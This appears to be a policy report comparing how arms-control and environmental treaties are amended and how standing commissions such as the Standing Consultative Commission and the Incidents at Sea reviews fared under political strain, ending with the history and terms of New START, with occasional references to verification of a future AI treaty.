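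The 1987 Montreal Protocol controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Article 6 requires the parties to assess the controls at least every four years, using reports from panels of experts. The three main panels cover the science of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the technology and cost of replacing the chemicals.

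The parties can then "adjust" the limits and deadlines for chemicals the protocol already covers. Paragraph 9 of UNEP's *Article 2*, the current text as published by the UN Environment Programme, sets out the steps:

1. The secretariat sends a proposal to the parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The parties try to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, they may adopt the adjustment by two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries covered by special rules and a majority of the other parties.
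4. The adjustment binds every party, normally six months after the UN sends out formal notice of it.

Suppose 150 developing countries and 48 others vote on an adjustment. It needs 132 votes, which the developing countries could supply alone, but 24 of the other 48 could block it by voting against it. No single country could block it. The parties have so far made all their adjustments by consensus, though governments that object know the others could outvote them.

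These adjustments can be substantial. The original protocol, which the US Senate approved by 83 votes to 0 in 1988, required a 50 percent cut in the main CFCs by the late 1990s. Two years after that vote, in London, the parties adjusted the cut to a complete phase-out by 2000. According to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), they adopted this change on 29 June 1990 and it entered into force on 7 March 1991. Another set of adjustments, recorded in the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), also took about eight months to enter into force.

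The experts' reports matter because they give the parties a shared account of which replacements exist and what they cost. The agenda for talks in 2007, as reproduced by the Government of Taiwan, listed the technology panel's report on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which are less damaging substitutes for CFCs, directly before proposals to phase out HCFCs faster. That September the parties made the final deadlines ten years earlier. The change took effect in May 2008 without a new vote in the Senate.

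Adding a chemical is harder because it requires a ratified amendment. Under paragraph 10, the parties must follow Article 9 of the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, the protocol's parent treaty. The protocol's 1987 text, also published by UNEP, contained a line making such decisions effective after a two-thirds vote, but the current text does not. The London meeting adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The amendment, which covered additional chemicals, took effect in August 1992, 17 months after the adjustments, and bound only the states that ratified it.

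The difference matters most when a government changes. In October 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to add hydrofluorocarbons to the treaty. These gases do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. Barack Obama left office three months later, and Donald Trump never sent the amendment to the Senate. Joe Biden did, and the Senate approved it in September 2022, nearly six years after Kigali. The amendment's text, published by the Government of Canada, also let the parties adjust the figures for how strongly each gas warms the climate. A state that ratified it therefore agreed to both the new limits and later changes to them.

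### The Chemical Weapons Convention and Novichok

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans every toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including those not listed in its annex. The annex sorts particular chemicals into three schedules. A chemical in Schedule 1, the strictest, is subject to declaration and inspection even when a laboratory makes it for permitted research. Because adding a chemical to a schedule extends the checks but not the ban, the parties could treat it as a technical change.

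Article XV sets a timetable for such changes. Any party may send a proposal to the Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate it. Within 90 days of the proposal, the 41-member Executive Council recommends whether to adopt it. The change passes if no party objects within another 90 days, and enters into force 180 days after the Director-General announces its approval. If nobody objects, the process takes about a year.

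If a member objects, the proposal goes to the next Conference of the States Parties, where members seek consensus and, failing that, can decide by a two-thirds vote. The procedure cannot be used to change some rules, including those for challenge inspections, which one member can demand at another's facilities on short notice.

In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent, a type Soviet scientists had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. No Novichok was on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, its lists of controlled chemicals. On 16 October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks, according to *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons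 (OPCW), which carries out the convention.

Russia made a rival proposal in late November. According to CBW Events, which reports on the convention's meetings, Russia's proposal contained five families of chemicals, and both proposals covered the chemical used in Salisbury. The Council approved the Western proposal by consensus on 14 January 2019, exactly 90 days after its submission. Russia did not block the decision but refused to associate itself with it. Its mission told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that it had insisted that the final report include its position.

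The next Council meeting, in February, was less cordial. In a statement published by the OPCW (2019), Russia complained that the Western proposal was too narrow and had "political overtones", and that officials had ignored the information Russia had sent. *Statement by Nicola Stewart, Deputy Permanent Representative of the UK* (2019) called the Western proposal a direct response to Salisbury. Many delegations accepted the first four families on Russia's list but doubted that the fifth met the criteria for Schedule 1. The Council voted on the Russian proposal on 25 February and did not adopt it.

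On 9 April, days before the 90-day deadline, Russia objected to the Western proposal and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian one. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia's foreign ministry called the Western proposal scientifically substandard, while the British ambassador called the objection a "cynical attempt" to weaken the OPCW. Both proposals then had to go to the Conference in November.

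On 27 November the Conference adopted both by consensus, without the fifth family in Russia's original list. Chemistry World noted that these were the first chemicals the members had added since the convention took effect in 1997. The additions entered into force on 7 June 2020, nearly 20 months after the Western proposal. Without the objection, the Western proposal would have taken effect about eight months earlier, around October 2019.

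Russia had reasons to settle. It could delay the change but not veto it, and the other members had already shown they were willing to vote. In June 2018 they had outvoted Russia, 82 to 24, to give the OPCW power to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The agreement also let Russia put some of its own chemicals on the list, and the new entries contained no finding about who had carried out the Salisbury attack. At the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, negotiators were stuck on a sentence about Iran and did not customarily vote on a final document.

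### Technical changes under START

START I had only a few parties, and most of its work was between Washington and Moscow. Its protocols set out hundreds of details on how to measure missiles, send notifications and conduct inspections. Amendments under Article XVIII had to go through the same procedures as the original treaty, but the protocols let the parties make changes through the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission if these did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". Article XV of New START made the same distinction for its own commission.

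*Governing dual-use technologies*, by Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), explains that the START commissions decided by consensus. A change could take effect as soon as both countries agreed. If inspectors found that a measuring procedure did not work for a new type of launcher, the two delegations could rewrite the procedure, but they could not raise the limit on warheads this way.

Governments and legislatures may disagree about which changes are substantive, even when the treaty seems clear, and this can give opponents another chance to block them. In the 1990s American and Russian negotiators tried to settle which defences against shorter-range missiles the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed. Bill Clinton's officials at first saw this as clarification, but Congress passed a law requiring any substantive change to go through the treaty process. The two countries signed agreements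 in 1997, but Clinton never submitted them to the Senate, where opponents of the treaty could have defeated them. In 2000 the Russian parliament made START II's entry into force depend on approval of those agreements, which helped to keep it from taking effect.

### How the procedures compare

| | Montreal Protocol adjustment | Chemical Weapons Convention annex change | START commission change |
|---|---|---|---|
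| What the parties may change | Limits and deadlines for chemicals already covered | Chemical schedules and most technical rules | Details that leave substantive rights alone |
| Time from proposal to effect | About 14 months | About a year, or nearly 20 months for Novichok | As soon as both sides agree |
| Who can block | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group | Any party can delay; more than a third of those voting can block | Either side |
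| What a legislature gives up | Control over how far and how fast to cut | Control over which chemicals need declaration and inspection | Control over procedures |

The START procedure can be the fastest, but it stops working if one side refuses to meet or agree. Larger groups that decide by consensus have the same weakness. The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a political commitment to coordinate controls on exports of arms and sensitive technology, update their lists by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates on its own. The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure was slower than START's in 2019, but a hostile Russia could only delay the result.

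### Binding changes without consent

If a treaty's members can outvote a government to change the terms, critics can object that the change binds people whose representatives never agreed to it. The US Senate approved a 50 percent cut in CFCs, and the parties later turned it into a ban. The objection is stronger when most of the voting states have little to lose. A great power with a large industry or arsenal may refuse to join a treaty if states with neither could later tighten its limits.

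A US federal appeals court raised a version of this concern in a 2006 case. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the government had allowed farmers more methyl bromide, a pesticide, than the Montreal Protocol's parties had approved. The court ruled that the parties' decisions on such exemptions were not law that American courts could enforce, and warned that treating them as law would raise serious constitutional questions about giving lawmaking power to an international body. The case did not concern adjustments, but it suggests that changes made through a treaty's simplified procedure may bind a country internationally without being enforceable in its courts.

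Treaty drafters can meet the objection mainly by letting states opt out, restricting what the procedure may change, or weighting the votes.

Amendments to the World Health Organization's rules on reporting and controlling outbreaks bind members that don't reject them by a deadline. Members adopted amendments in June 2024, with the support of Biden's government and a deadline of July 2025. Trump's government rejected them, and they took effect for most other members that September. This opt-out let the others go ahead, but it also let a new president avoid the change by sending a letter. That may be tolerable for health rules, but in an arms treaty an opt-out could let one party keep a weapon that its rivals had just given up, and the rivals would probably opt out too.

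Restricting the procedure protects legislatures without splitting the parties into groups with different duties. START and the Chemical Weapons Convention both take this approach, which is why the Novichok change could bind Russia without banning any new weapon. But technology may make change most urgent in the subjects governments most want to protect, such as intrusive inspections and numerical limits.

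Weighted votes give the states with the most at stake more influence. Under the Montreal Protocol's 1987 rules, a two-thirds vote for an adjustment also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. A few large consumers could therefore block a change together. The later requirement of separate majorities protected developing countries as a group, even though they consumed less. A treaty on weapons could weight votes by arsenal size, but that would reward the states that had built the most.

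Helfer cites a related point by the legal scholar Richard Bilder, that a treaty that is easy to leave has less need for narrower safeguards. But a change can bind a government before it is able to withdraw. Under the Montreal Protocol, a party normally needs a year to leave, while an adjustment binds it after about six months' notice.

There is only limited evidence that such procedures keep great powers out. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention. But those procedures may have been easier to accept because industry had found substitutes for most uses of CFCs, and new entries in the chemical schedules mainly added reporting and inspection. In START, which limited the two largest nuclear arsenals, both governments kept a veto over even technical changes. This gives some reason to doubt that either would have accepted a majority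 vote on its missiles.

### Automatic triggers

Negotiators can avoid a later vote by writing a future change into the treaty, along with the event that triggers it. The 1987 Montreal Protocol scheduled its 50 percent cut to begin in July 1998 unless two-thirds of those voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. The deeper cut would therefore happen by default, and those who wanted to stop it had to assemble the majority.

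Arms control researchers often use "trigger" for whatever starts an inspection. In *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms* (2026), Schwab asks whether nuclear agreements have a design of their own that could be carried over to AI. The sample covers agreements since 1963 on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons signed by at least one of the United States, Russia and China, and excludes unilateral pledges. It allows nuclear agreements to be compared with chemical and biological ones, but provides little evidence about treaties between smaller states, which might need different triggers because none of them can count on a great power's satellites.

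*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) came out of the same Uppsala research event in April 2026 as Schwab's study and the work on unratified treaties. It records whether inspections under 31 agreements were triggered automatically or whether a state could delay or refuse them, and combines this with five other features, including how much inspectors may see, in a score from 0 to 100. START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. Open Skies scored 36.47, partly because of its automatic triggers, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82 and the Antarctic Treaty 17.35.

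Miars and colleagues conclude that treaties should prioritize automatic triggers and deep access, because verification depends on them when relations make cheating most likely. Their score cannot support this conclusion, because they chose its weights themselves and did not compare it with how well states complied. The score does not track survival either, since the three highest-scoring treaties are no longer in force, while the Antarctic Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention still are. This may be another case of the selection problem, in which distrustful rivals insist on the strictest inspections.

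The case for automatic triggers is stronger where states are reluctant to accuse one another. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) argue that states don't make such requests when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. They propose that unusual patterns of computing should prompt inspections under an AI treaty even if no government has complained.

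The parties would still have to decide which patterns count as unusual and revise that decision as the technology changed. Leklem and Maheshwari estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so a Montreal Protocol adjustment or a chemical annex change could come after the next generation of systems. A commission like START's could act sooner, but only while both rivals were willing to agree.

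## Do regular meetings keep working when relations are bad?

A commission that decides by consensus is useful only if both sides attend. Cancelling a meeting is one of the easiest ways for a government to show anger, but it also takes away a chance for the two sides to settle their differences. Some rivals have kept to their schedule through invasions and wars, while others have stopped meeting over a single visit or attack.

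### What a standing commission does

A standing commission is a permanent body of the parties' officials that meets regularly to settle questions of compliance and implementation. It may spend weeks on a detail such as how to dismantle a missile silo, whereas a review conference judges the whole treaty every few years. Most commissions cannot order a state to do anything. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted the 128 agreements in the Uppsala database by their level of oversight. At the highest level an independent body checks compliance, and at the next states report on themselves. Below that is consultation, in which parties can raise concerns but no procedure binds them. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements had no oversight. Standing commissions mostly provide consultation, although great powers can use their own satellites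 to check much of what other parties tell them.

The best-documented example is the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up to oversee the ABM Treaty on missile defences and the SALT I Interim Agreement. Under its founding *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972), each government appointed a commissioner and a deputy. The commission had to meet at least twice a year, normally in Geneva, and either commissioner could call an extra session. Soldiers, diplomats, scientists and intelligence officers advised the commissioners and deputies. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), the commission held eight sessions between May 1973 and May 1976, which lasted from just over two weeks to eleven weeks.

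The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) explains how the United States raised a complaint. Intelligence analysts compared what they saw with the text of the agreements. If something looked wrong, a group from several departments reviewed the evidence, and the president decided whether to raise it. The American commissioner then presented the question in Geneva, usually after warning his Soviet counterpart. The Soviet side could answer there or send a message between sessions. The commission had no judge and took no votes, so a dispute ended when the complaining government was satisfied by an explanation or by an end to the activity.

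The Standing Consultative Commission's rules required it to meet in private and allowed it to publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed. Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner, told senators that privacy let a government ask about an ambiguous activity before outsiders concluded that it was a violation. He added that the rule gave neither commissioner a veto over what the American government could disclose. His successor, Robert Buchheim, admitted that the secrecy conflicted with the American preference for openness, though the government reported specific understandings to committees of Congress.

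### Small disputes in the 1970s

In 1973 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was digging silos of an unfamiliar design. The Interim Agreement banned new launchers for long-range land-based missiles. Soviet officials replied that the silos would hold launch-control equipment. The Americans kept asking about the silos and watching them, and in early 1977 they closed the matter because their own intelligence supported the Soviet answer.

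A second complaint concerned the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet air defence system. The ABM Treaty banned testing air defence radars against long-range missiles, and in 1973 and 1974 the Americans saw signs that the SA-5 radar had tracked such missiles in flight. The Soviet side denied any such test, but the activity stopped shortly after the United States raised the issue. Because the accusation was private, it was easier for the Soviet Union to change its behaviour without admitting anything.

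The commission also wrote procedures for dismantling weapons above the agreed limits, which it finished in 1974. The Soviet Union then reported that it had dismantled some surplus test launchers, but the Americans found that it had not fully followed the procedures. The launchers had no military importance, but the United States raised the matter to prevent careless reporting from becoming normal.

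A former official of the American arms control agency wrote in *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record* (Los Angeles Times) that by 1979 the commission had satisfactorily resolved eight American complaints and six Soviet ones. That count is slightly generous, because the commission did not itself settle the American complaint about the SS-19, a missile much larger than the one it replaced. The Interim Agreement restricted "heavy" missiles without defining them, and the Soviet Union had refused to accept the American definition. The commission could not supply a definition, so the two governments moved the question to the SALT II talks, which produced one.

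These successes were also fairly easy to achieve, because relations were good for most of the decade and the Soviet Union gave up little when it switched off a radar or explained a silo.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outward, so that they could warn of an attack but not easily help guide a defence of the interior. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory. The Soviet Union claimed it was for tracking satellites, which the treaty permitted.

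The United States raised the issue of the radar from July 1983 onwards, in the commission and elsewhere, but the commission never settled it. The commission was in its sixteenth session in the autumn of 1979 and had completed its thirty-fourth by the summer of 1988, so it still met about twice a year under Ronald Reagan. But his government used it differently. *Arms Control Discourse*, an academic thesis, describes the commission as particularly active under Jimmy Carter and heavily downplayed in Reagan's first term, when public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion harder. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept". The former arms control official claimed that Weinberger had ordered the American commissioner to accuse the Soviet side and not to explore the facts with it.

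The commission was still of some use even then. In June 1985, two years into the dispute over Krasnoyarsk, it produced two "common understandings", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*. One of them covered the use of air defence equipment during missile tests, an issue left over from the 1970s.

By 1988 the United States was no longer trying to negotiate over the radar. Reagan's instructions for that summer's review of the ABM Treaty, published in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, required the delegation to state the American position without bargaining, avoid technical discussion and finish within a week. The position was that the Soviet Union had to demolish the buildings and blow up their foundations. The Americans also argued that the review made the commission's second session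 of the year unnecessary, although the founding memorandum required two sessions a year and the Soviet side wanted to hold the second.

The American position had some merit, because the radar was a violation. In September 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze promised to dismantle it, and the next month he admitted to the Soviet parliament that it had broken the treaty. By then Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a new agreement on long-range missiles, which the United States had refused to conclude while the radar stood. A commission of technical officials is well placed to clear up a misunderstanding, but it can do little when a government has knowingly built something forbidden, because only the leadership can decide to destroy it.

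### Two navies in the 1980s

American and Soviet warships spent much of the 1960s shadowing, blocking and sometimes hitting each other. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 set rules to prevent this, including a ban on simulated attacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, it also provided for three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, a channel for complaints through naval attachés, and a yearly meeting. The first review opened in Washington in May 1973. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) records that the head of the American delegation ordered his officers not to look for secrets and to accept that the Russians might be right. At the meeting, the two sides extended the agreement to merchant ships.

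The first serious strain came after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. In April 1980 the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules eight times around the *Harlan County*, an American landing ship watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that a Pentagon legal adviser objected, arguing that the Soviet Union could treat a postponement as a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the proper place to complain about the *Harlan County*. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the tours and most of the parties. The Soviet officers were offended and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

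The reviews of 1981, 1982 and 1983 were cordial and kept the same plain style. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreck. The US Navy protested through the agreement's channel, and the harassment stopped. At the 1984 review, one American admiral found the Soviet officers anxious to restore confidence.

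The two navies missed the meeting due in 1985. A Soviet sentry had killed an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, in East Germany that March. In protest, Weinberger cut the social events from the meeting, and the Soviet delegation did not come. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Skip Annual Talks With U.S. on Safety at Sea* reported that this was the first time the meeting had not taken place on schedule, and that both governments still considered the talks important and would look for another date. The newspaper's editorial *Weinberger Scuttles Sense* blamed him for the cancellation.

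Captain Edward Melanson, who served on several American delegations, thought the Soviet officers valued the agreement partly for its prestige, because it let them deal with the US Navy as equals. If he was right, Weinberger took away much of what they came for when he cut the dinners, which would help explain why the Soviet navy gave up the safety talks in response.

The reviews continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. The U.S. Naval Institute mentions breaks of several years, but the navies met again after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. They held reviews in June 2016, in July 2017, in Moscow in July 2018 (U.S. Navy, 2018) and in Washington a year later. The pandemic prevented a meeting in 2020, according to Defense Mirror, a military news site. MilitarySpot's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual Consultations* (2021) reports a meeting in Moscow on 25 May 2021. It is unclear whether the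 navies have met since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

### Contact that needs no discussion

The least demanding kind of regular contact is a message that one side sends and the other receives. In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, and they linked them the following spring. Duty officers at the centers work day and night, exchanging the notifications that arms control agreements require, such as advance notice of a missile test, in standard formats that leave little to interpret. Leaders have separate lines for talking in a crisis.

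The centres have kept operating during the war in Ukraine, even though Russia stopped most of its reporting under New START in 2023. On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new type of medium-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It had warned the United States through the centres about half an hour earlier, which reduced the risk that American officers would mistake the missile for a nuclear one.

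India and Pakistan agreed in December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities and to exchange lists of the facilities' locations every 1 January. They first exchanged lists in 1992 and have done so every year since, including after fighting in Kargil in 1999, during a standoff between their armies in January 2002, after the Mumbai attacks of 2008 and after the air strikes of 2019. In May 2025 they fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft, but they still exchanged lists for the thirty-fifth time on 1 January 2026.

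The exchange requires very little of either side. Diplomats hand over the lists in New Delhi and Islamabad on the same day, without meeting. No inspector checks the lists, and in the early years each country reportedly suspected the other of leaving out a site. But each has a strong interest in keeping bombs away from reactors near its own cities and fields, and neither gains an advantage from withholding its list. Wan and colleagues write that nothing slows the collapse of treaties without enforcement when trust declines. The India-Pakistan agreement has no enforcement either, and the two countries had little trust to begin with. It has lasted because both benefit from it and lose almost nothing by keeping it.

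### The commission that could not save the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty had a standing commission too, the Special Verification Commission, but it met only when a party asked. It had less to do after inspections ended in 2001, and it held no sessions between 2003 and 2016. In those years Russia developed a ground-launched cruise missile that the United States believed could fly farther than 500 kilometres, the lower limit of the treaty's ban. American officials raised the missile with Russia in 2013 and in July 2014 publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty.

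The commission finally met in November 2016 and again in December 2017. Russia denied the violation and accused the United States of breaking the treaty, claiming that US missile defence launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch canister to journalists and foreign officers. The United States replied that nobody could judge a missile's range by looking at it, and gave notice of withdrawal the next month.

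Earlier meetings might have helped a little. By the time the commission met, Russia had tested the missile for years and was about to deploy it, which made it harder to give up. But the dispute resembled Krasnoyarsk more than the complaints of the 1970s. The United States was accusing Russia of deliberately breaking the treaty's main rule, and unlike in the Krasnoyarsk case, Moscow had no new leader who wanted to settle. The evidence was also harder to agree on. Satellites could show where the Krasnoyarsk radar stood and which way it faced, but a missile's range depends on its fuel and engine, which satellites can't see.

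### US-China maritime talks

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It provided for yearly talks on safety at sea and in the air, but unlike the Incidents at Sea Agreement it contained no rules about how ships and aircraft should behave. The two governments added such rules in 2014, as political commitments.

China has repeatedly halted the maritime talks in response to American policy on other matters. It suspended military contacts in early 2010 over arms sales to Taiwan, and the maritime talks resumed that October. In December 2020 the Chinese delegation did not appear for an online meeting after a dispute over the agenda. The two sides met in December 2021. On 5 August 2022, days after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled the maritime talks and two other kinds of military contact.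 The talks resumed in April 2024, after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to restore military contacts.

The Air Force Safety Center's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety* cites an American count of more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of aircraft between 2021 and 2023, more than in the previous decade. The count begins before China cancelled the talks in August 2022, so the cancellation cannot explain all of the interceptions. The same Chinese policy may have led to both the increase and the cancellation.

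*Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) distinguishes technical risks, such as two ships manoeuvring too close together, from political incidents, which a government uses to challenge a reading of international law. This distinction helps to explain why US-China talks have been less steady than US-Soviet ones. The American and Soviet navies mostly agreed that both could sail and fly on the high seas, and talked about how to do it safely. China objects to American surveillance near its coast at all, and for Chinese officials, rules that make surveillance flights safer may also make them easier to continue. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments now plan an incident line on AI risk.

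### The Indus Waters Treaty

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 gave India the three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the water of the three western ones, although these flow through Indian-held territory first. The Permanent Indus Commission has one commissioner from each country, usually an engineer. The commissioners must meet at least once a year, exchange data on river flows and tour the works along the rivers. If they cannot settle a question, a neutral expert or a court of arbitration can decide it.

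The commission outlasted the wars of 1965 and 1971 and the fighting of 1999. India suspended its meetings after an attack on an army base in September 2016, but the commissioners met again in March 2017. The last regular meeting took place in May 2022. By then the two countries were arguing over Indian hydroelectric dams and over whether a neutral expert or a court should hear the case. In January 2023 India demanded changes to the treaty.

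On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and the next day India said it was putting the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan stopped supporting terrorism. The treaty has no provision for this, and in June a court of arbitration ruled that it still had authority over the case already before it. India rejected the ruling. When rivers flooded that August, India still sent Pakistan warnings, but through its embassy rather than the Permanent Indus Commission.

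The attack was only one reason the commission failed. The commission had already gone almost three years without meeting, and a growing number of Indian officials thought the treaty gave Pakistan too much. India is also in a stronger position, because it lies upstream and needs Pakistan's data less than Pakistan needs India's.

### Which explanations fit

| Forum | Contact the agreement requires | Record under strain |
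|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission | Two sessions a year | Met through the 1980s but did not settle Krasnoyarsk |
| Incidents at Sea reviews | One meeting a year | Met from 1980 to 1984, missed the 1985 date |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Messages at any hour | Still carried a launch warning in November 2024 |
| India-Pakistan nuclear lists | Every 1 January | No exchange missed from 1992 to 2026 |
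| INF commission | Only on request | No sessions from 2003 until November 2016 |
| US-China maritime talks | One meeting a year | Missed in 2020, cancelled in 2022, resumed in 2024 |
| Indus commission | One meeting a year | No regular meeting after May 2022 |

Writing a date into the agreement seems to help. The lists have the most exact date and the best record, while the INF commission had no set date and went 13 years without a session. In 1980, the risk of being accused of a breach helped persuade a reluctant Pentagon to attend the naval review. But the US-China and Indus agreements also required yearly meetings, and those stopped anyway. A fixed date can get a reluctant party to attend, but it can't keep meetings going once a party has decided to stop them.

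The evidence is weaker for the idea that technical staff keep a forum going because they stay in their posts while ministers change. Engineers ran the Indus commission, but their governments overruled them. The president appointed the American commissioner to the Standing Consultative Commission, so Nixon, Carter and Reagan each had their own. The two navies fit the idea best. Their officers had a professional interest in avoiding collisions, and an Air University review of Winkler's book on the agreement concludes that the navies cooperated partly because of the political tension around them. But Weinberger could disrupt their talks with one instruction.

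Privacy helps officials settle disputes more than it helps them keep meeting. The Standing Consultative Commission had the same privacy rule in the 1980s as in the 1970s, and the INF commission also met in private. Privacy may even have made the Standing Consultative Commission easier to attack, since the public could see Weinberger's accusations but not most of the complaints the commission had settled. India and Pakistan announce their exchange of lists every year and keep only the contents secret.

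How the benefits are divided between the two governments explains more of the record. If cancelling a meeting would hurt one government much less than the other, that government can punish its rival with little harm to itself. The United States wanted the maritime talks more than China did, and Pakistan needed the Indus treaty more than India did. In both cases the government with less to lose walked away. With the nuclear lists and the launch warnings, both sides would lose about equally, so a government that stopped would hurt itself as much as its rival. The 1985 naval review also fits, because the Soviet delegation stayed away after Weinberger had reduced what the Soviet Union would lose by doing so.

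The idea that meetings survive when they are kept separate from other quarrels fits every case, but partly by definition, since a forum that a government cancels over Taiwan or terrorism has not stayed separate. It is more useful to ask whether negotiators can make a forum harder to link to other disputes. The Incidents at Sea Agreement gave the work to the navies and limited it to behaviour at sea, which let Soviet officers disown the invasion of Afghanistan. The Standing Consultative Commission had to judge compliance with the main limits on nuclear forces, and no president could leave that to specialists once he thought the other side was cheating.

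The contacts that lasted best were also the ones that asked least, so Downs and colleagues' caution about shallow agreements applies to them too.

Negotiators can at least make sure that one cancelled meeting does not end all contact. When the Soviet navy missed the 1985 review, the attachés could still pass complaints between Washington and Moscow. But either side can still refuse to use a channel. The United States and China had telephone lines between their militaries in February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The American defence secretary asked for a call, and his Chinese counterpart declined it.

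## What does the life of New START show?

New START combined most of the devices that other treaties used separately: a fixed term, an extension option, a withdrawal clause, inspections and a standing commission. It was in force for fifteen years, from 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026. In that time the American presidency passed from Barack Obama to Donald Trump, then to Joe Biden and back to Trump. For almost all of the treaty's last four years, Russia was fighting a full-scale war in Ukraine.

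### The terms

NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, a copy of the text from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, contains three limits, which each side had to meet within seven years:

- 1,550 deployed warheads, with each deployed bomber counted as one
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers
- 800 missile launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not

The two governments had to exchange figures on their forces twice a year and notify each other of changes in between. Each could carry out 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Satellite images can show silos and submarines but not how many warheads a missile carries, so inspectors at a missile or submarine base could pick one missile and count its warheads.

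A Bilateral Consultative Commission had to meet at least twice a year unless both sides agreed otherwise. The treaty was to last ten years and could be extended once, by up to five years. Either side could withdraw if it decided that its supreme interests were in jeopardy, and the treaty would end three months after the other side received notice. It had no article on suspension.

### The price of Senate approval

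Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the treaty in Prague on 8 April 2010. Senators led by Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, demanded a long-term plan and budget for modernising American nuclear weapons before they would consider it. Obama's government responded with plans to spend an average of $8.5 billion a year on the weapons complex (Liang and Kimball 2026, *New START on the Brink*). The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December by 71 votes to 26, though Kyl still voted against it. The spending Obama conceded has outlasted the treaty and has grown to $20 billion a year.

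Medvedev had asked for the two legislatures to vote at about the same time. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) explains that he wanted to avoid a repeat of START II, which the two legislatures approved four years apart and which never took effect. The Russian parliament finished approving New START in January 2011, five weeks after the Senate.

The commission first met that March and held five sessions in under two years. It settled practical matters such as inspection procedures and the sharing of data from missile tests. Inspections continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. According to the official figures, both sides met the limits by the February 2018 deadline. The 2011 figures come from Air & Space Forces Magazine and the rest from the Congressional Research Service.

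| | Deployed warheads | Deployed missiles and bombers | All launchers and bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 1,550 | 700 | 800 |
| United States, February 2011 | 1,800 | 882 | 1,124 |
| Russia, February 2011 | 1,537 | 521 | 865 |
| United States, February 2018 | 1,350 | 652 | 800 |
| Russia, February 2018 | 1,444 | 527 | 779 |
| United States, March 2021 | 1,357 | 651 | 800 |
| Russia, March 2021 | 1,456 | 517 | 767 |

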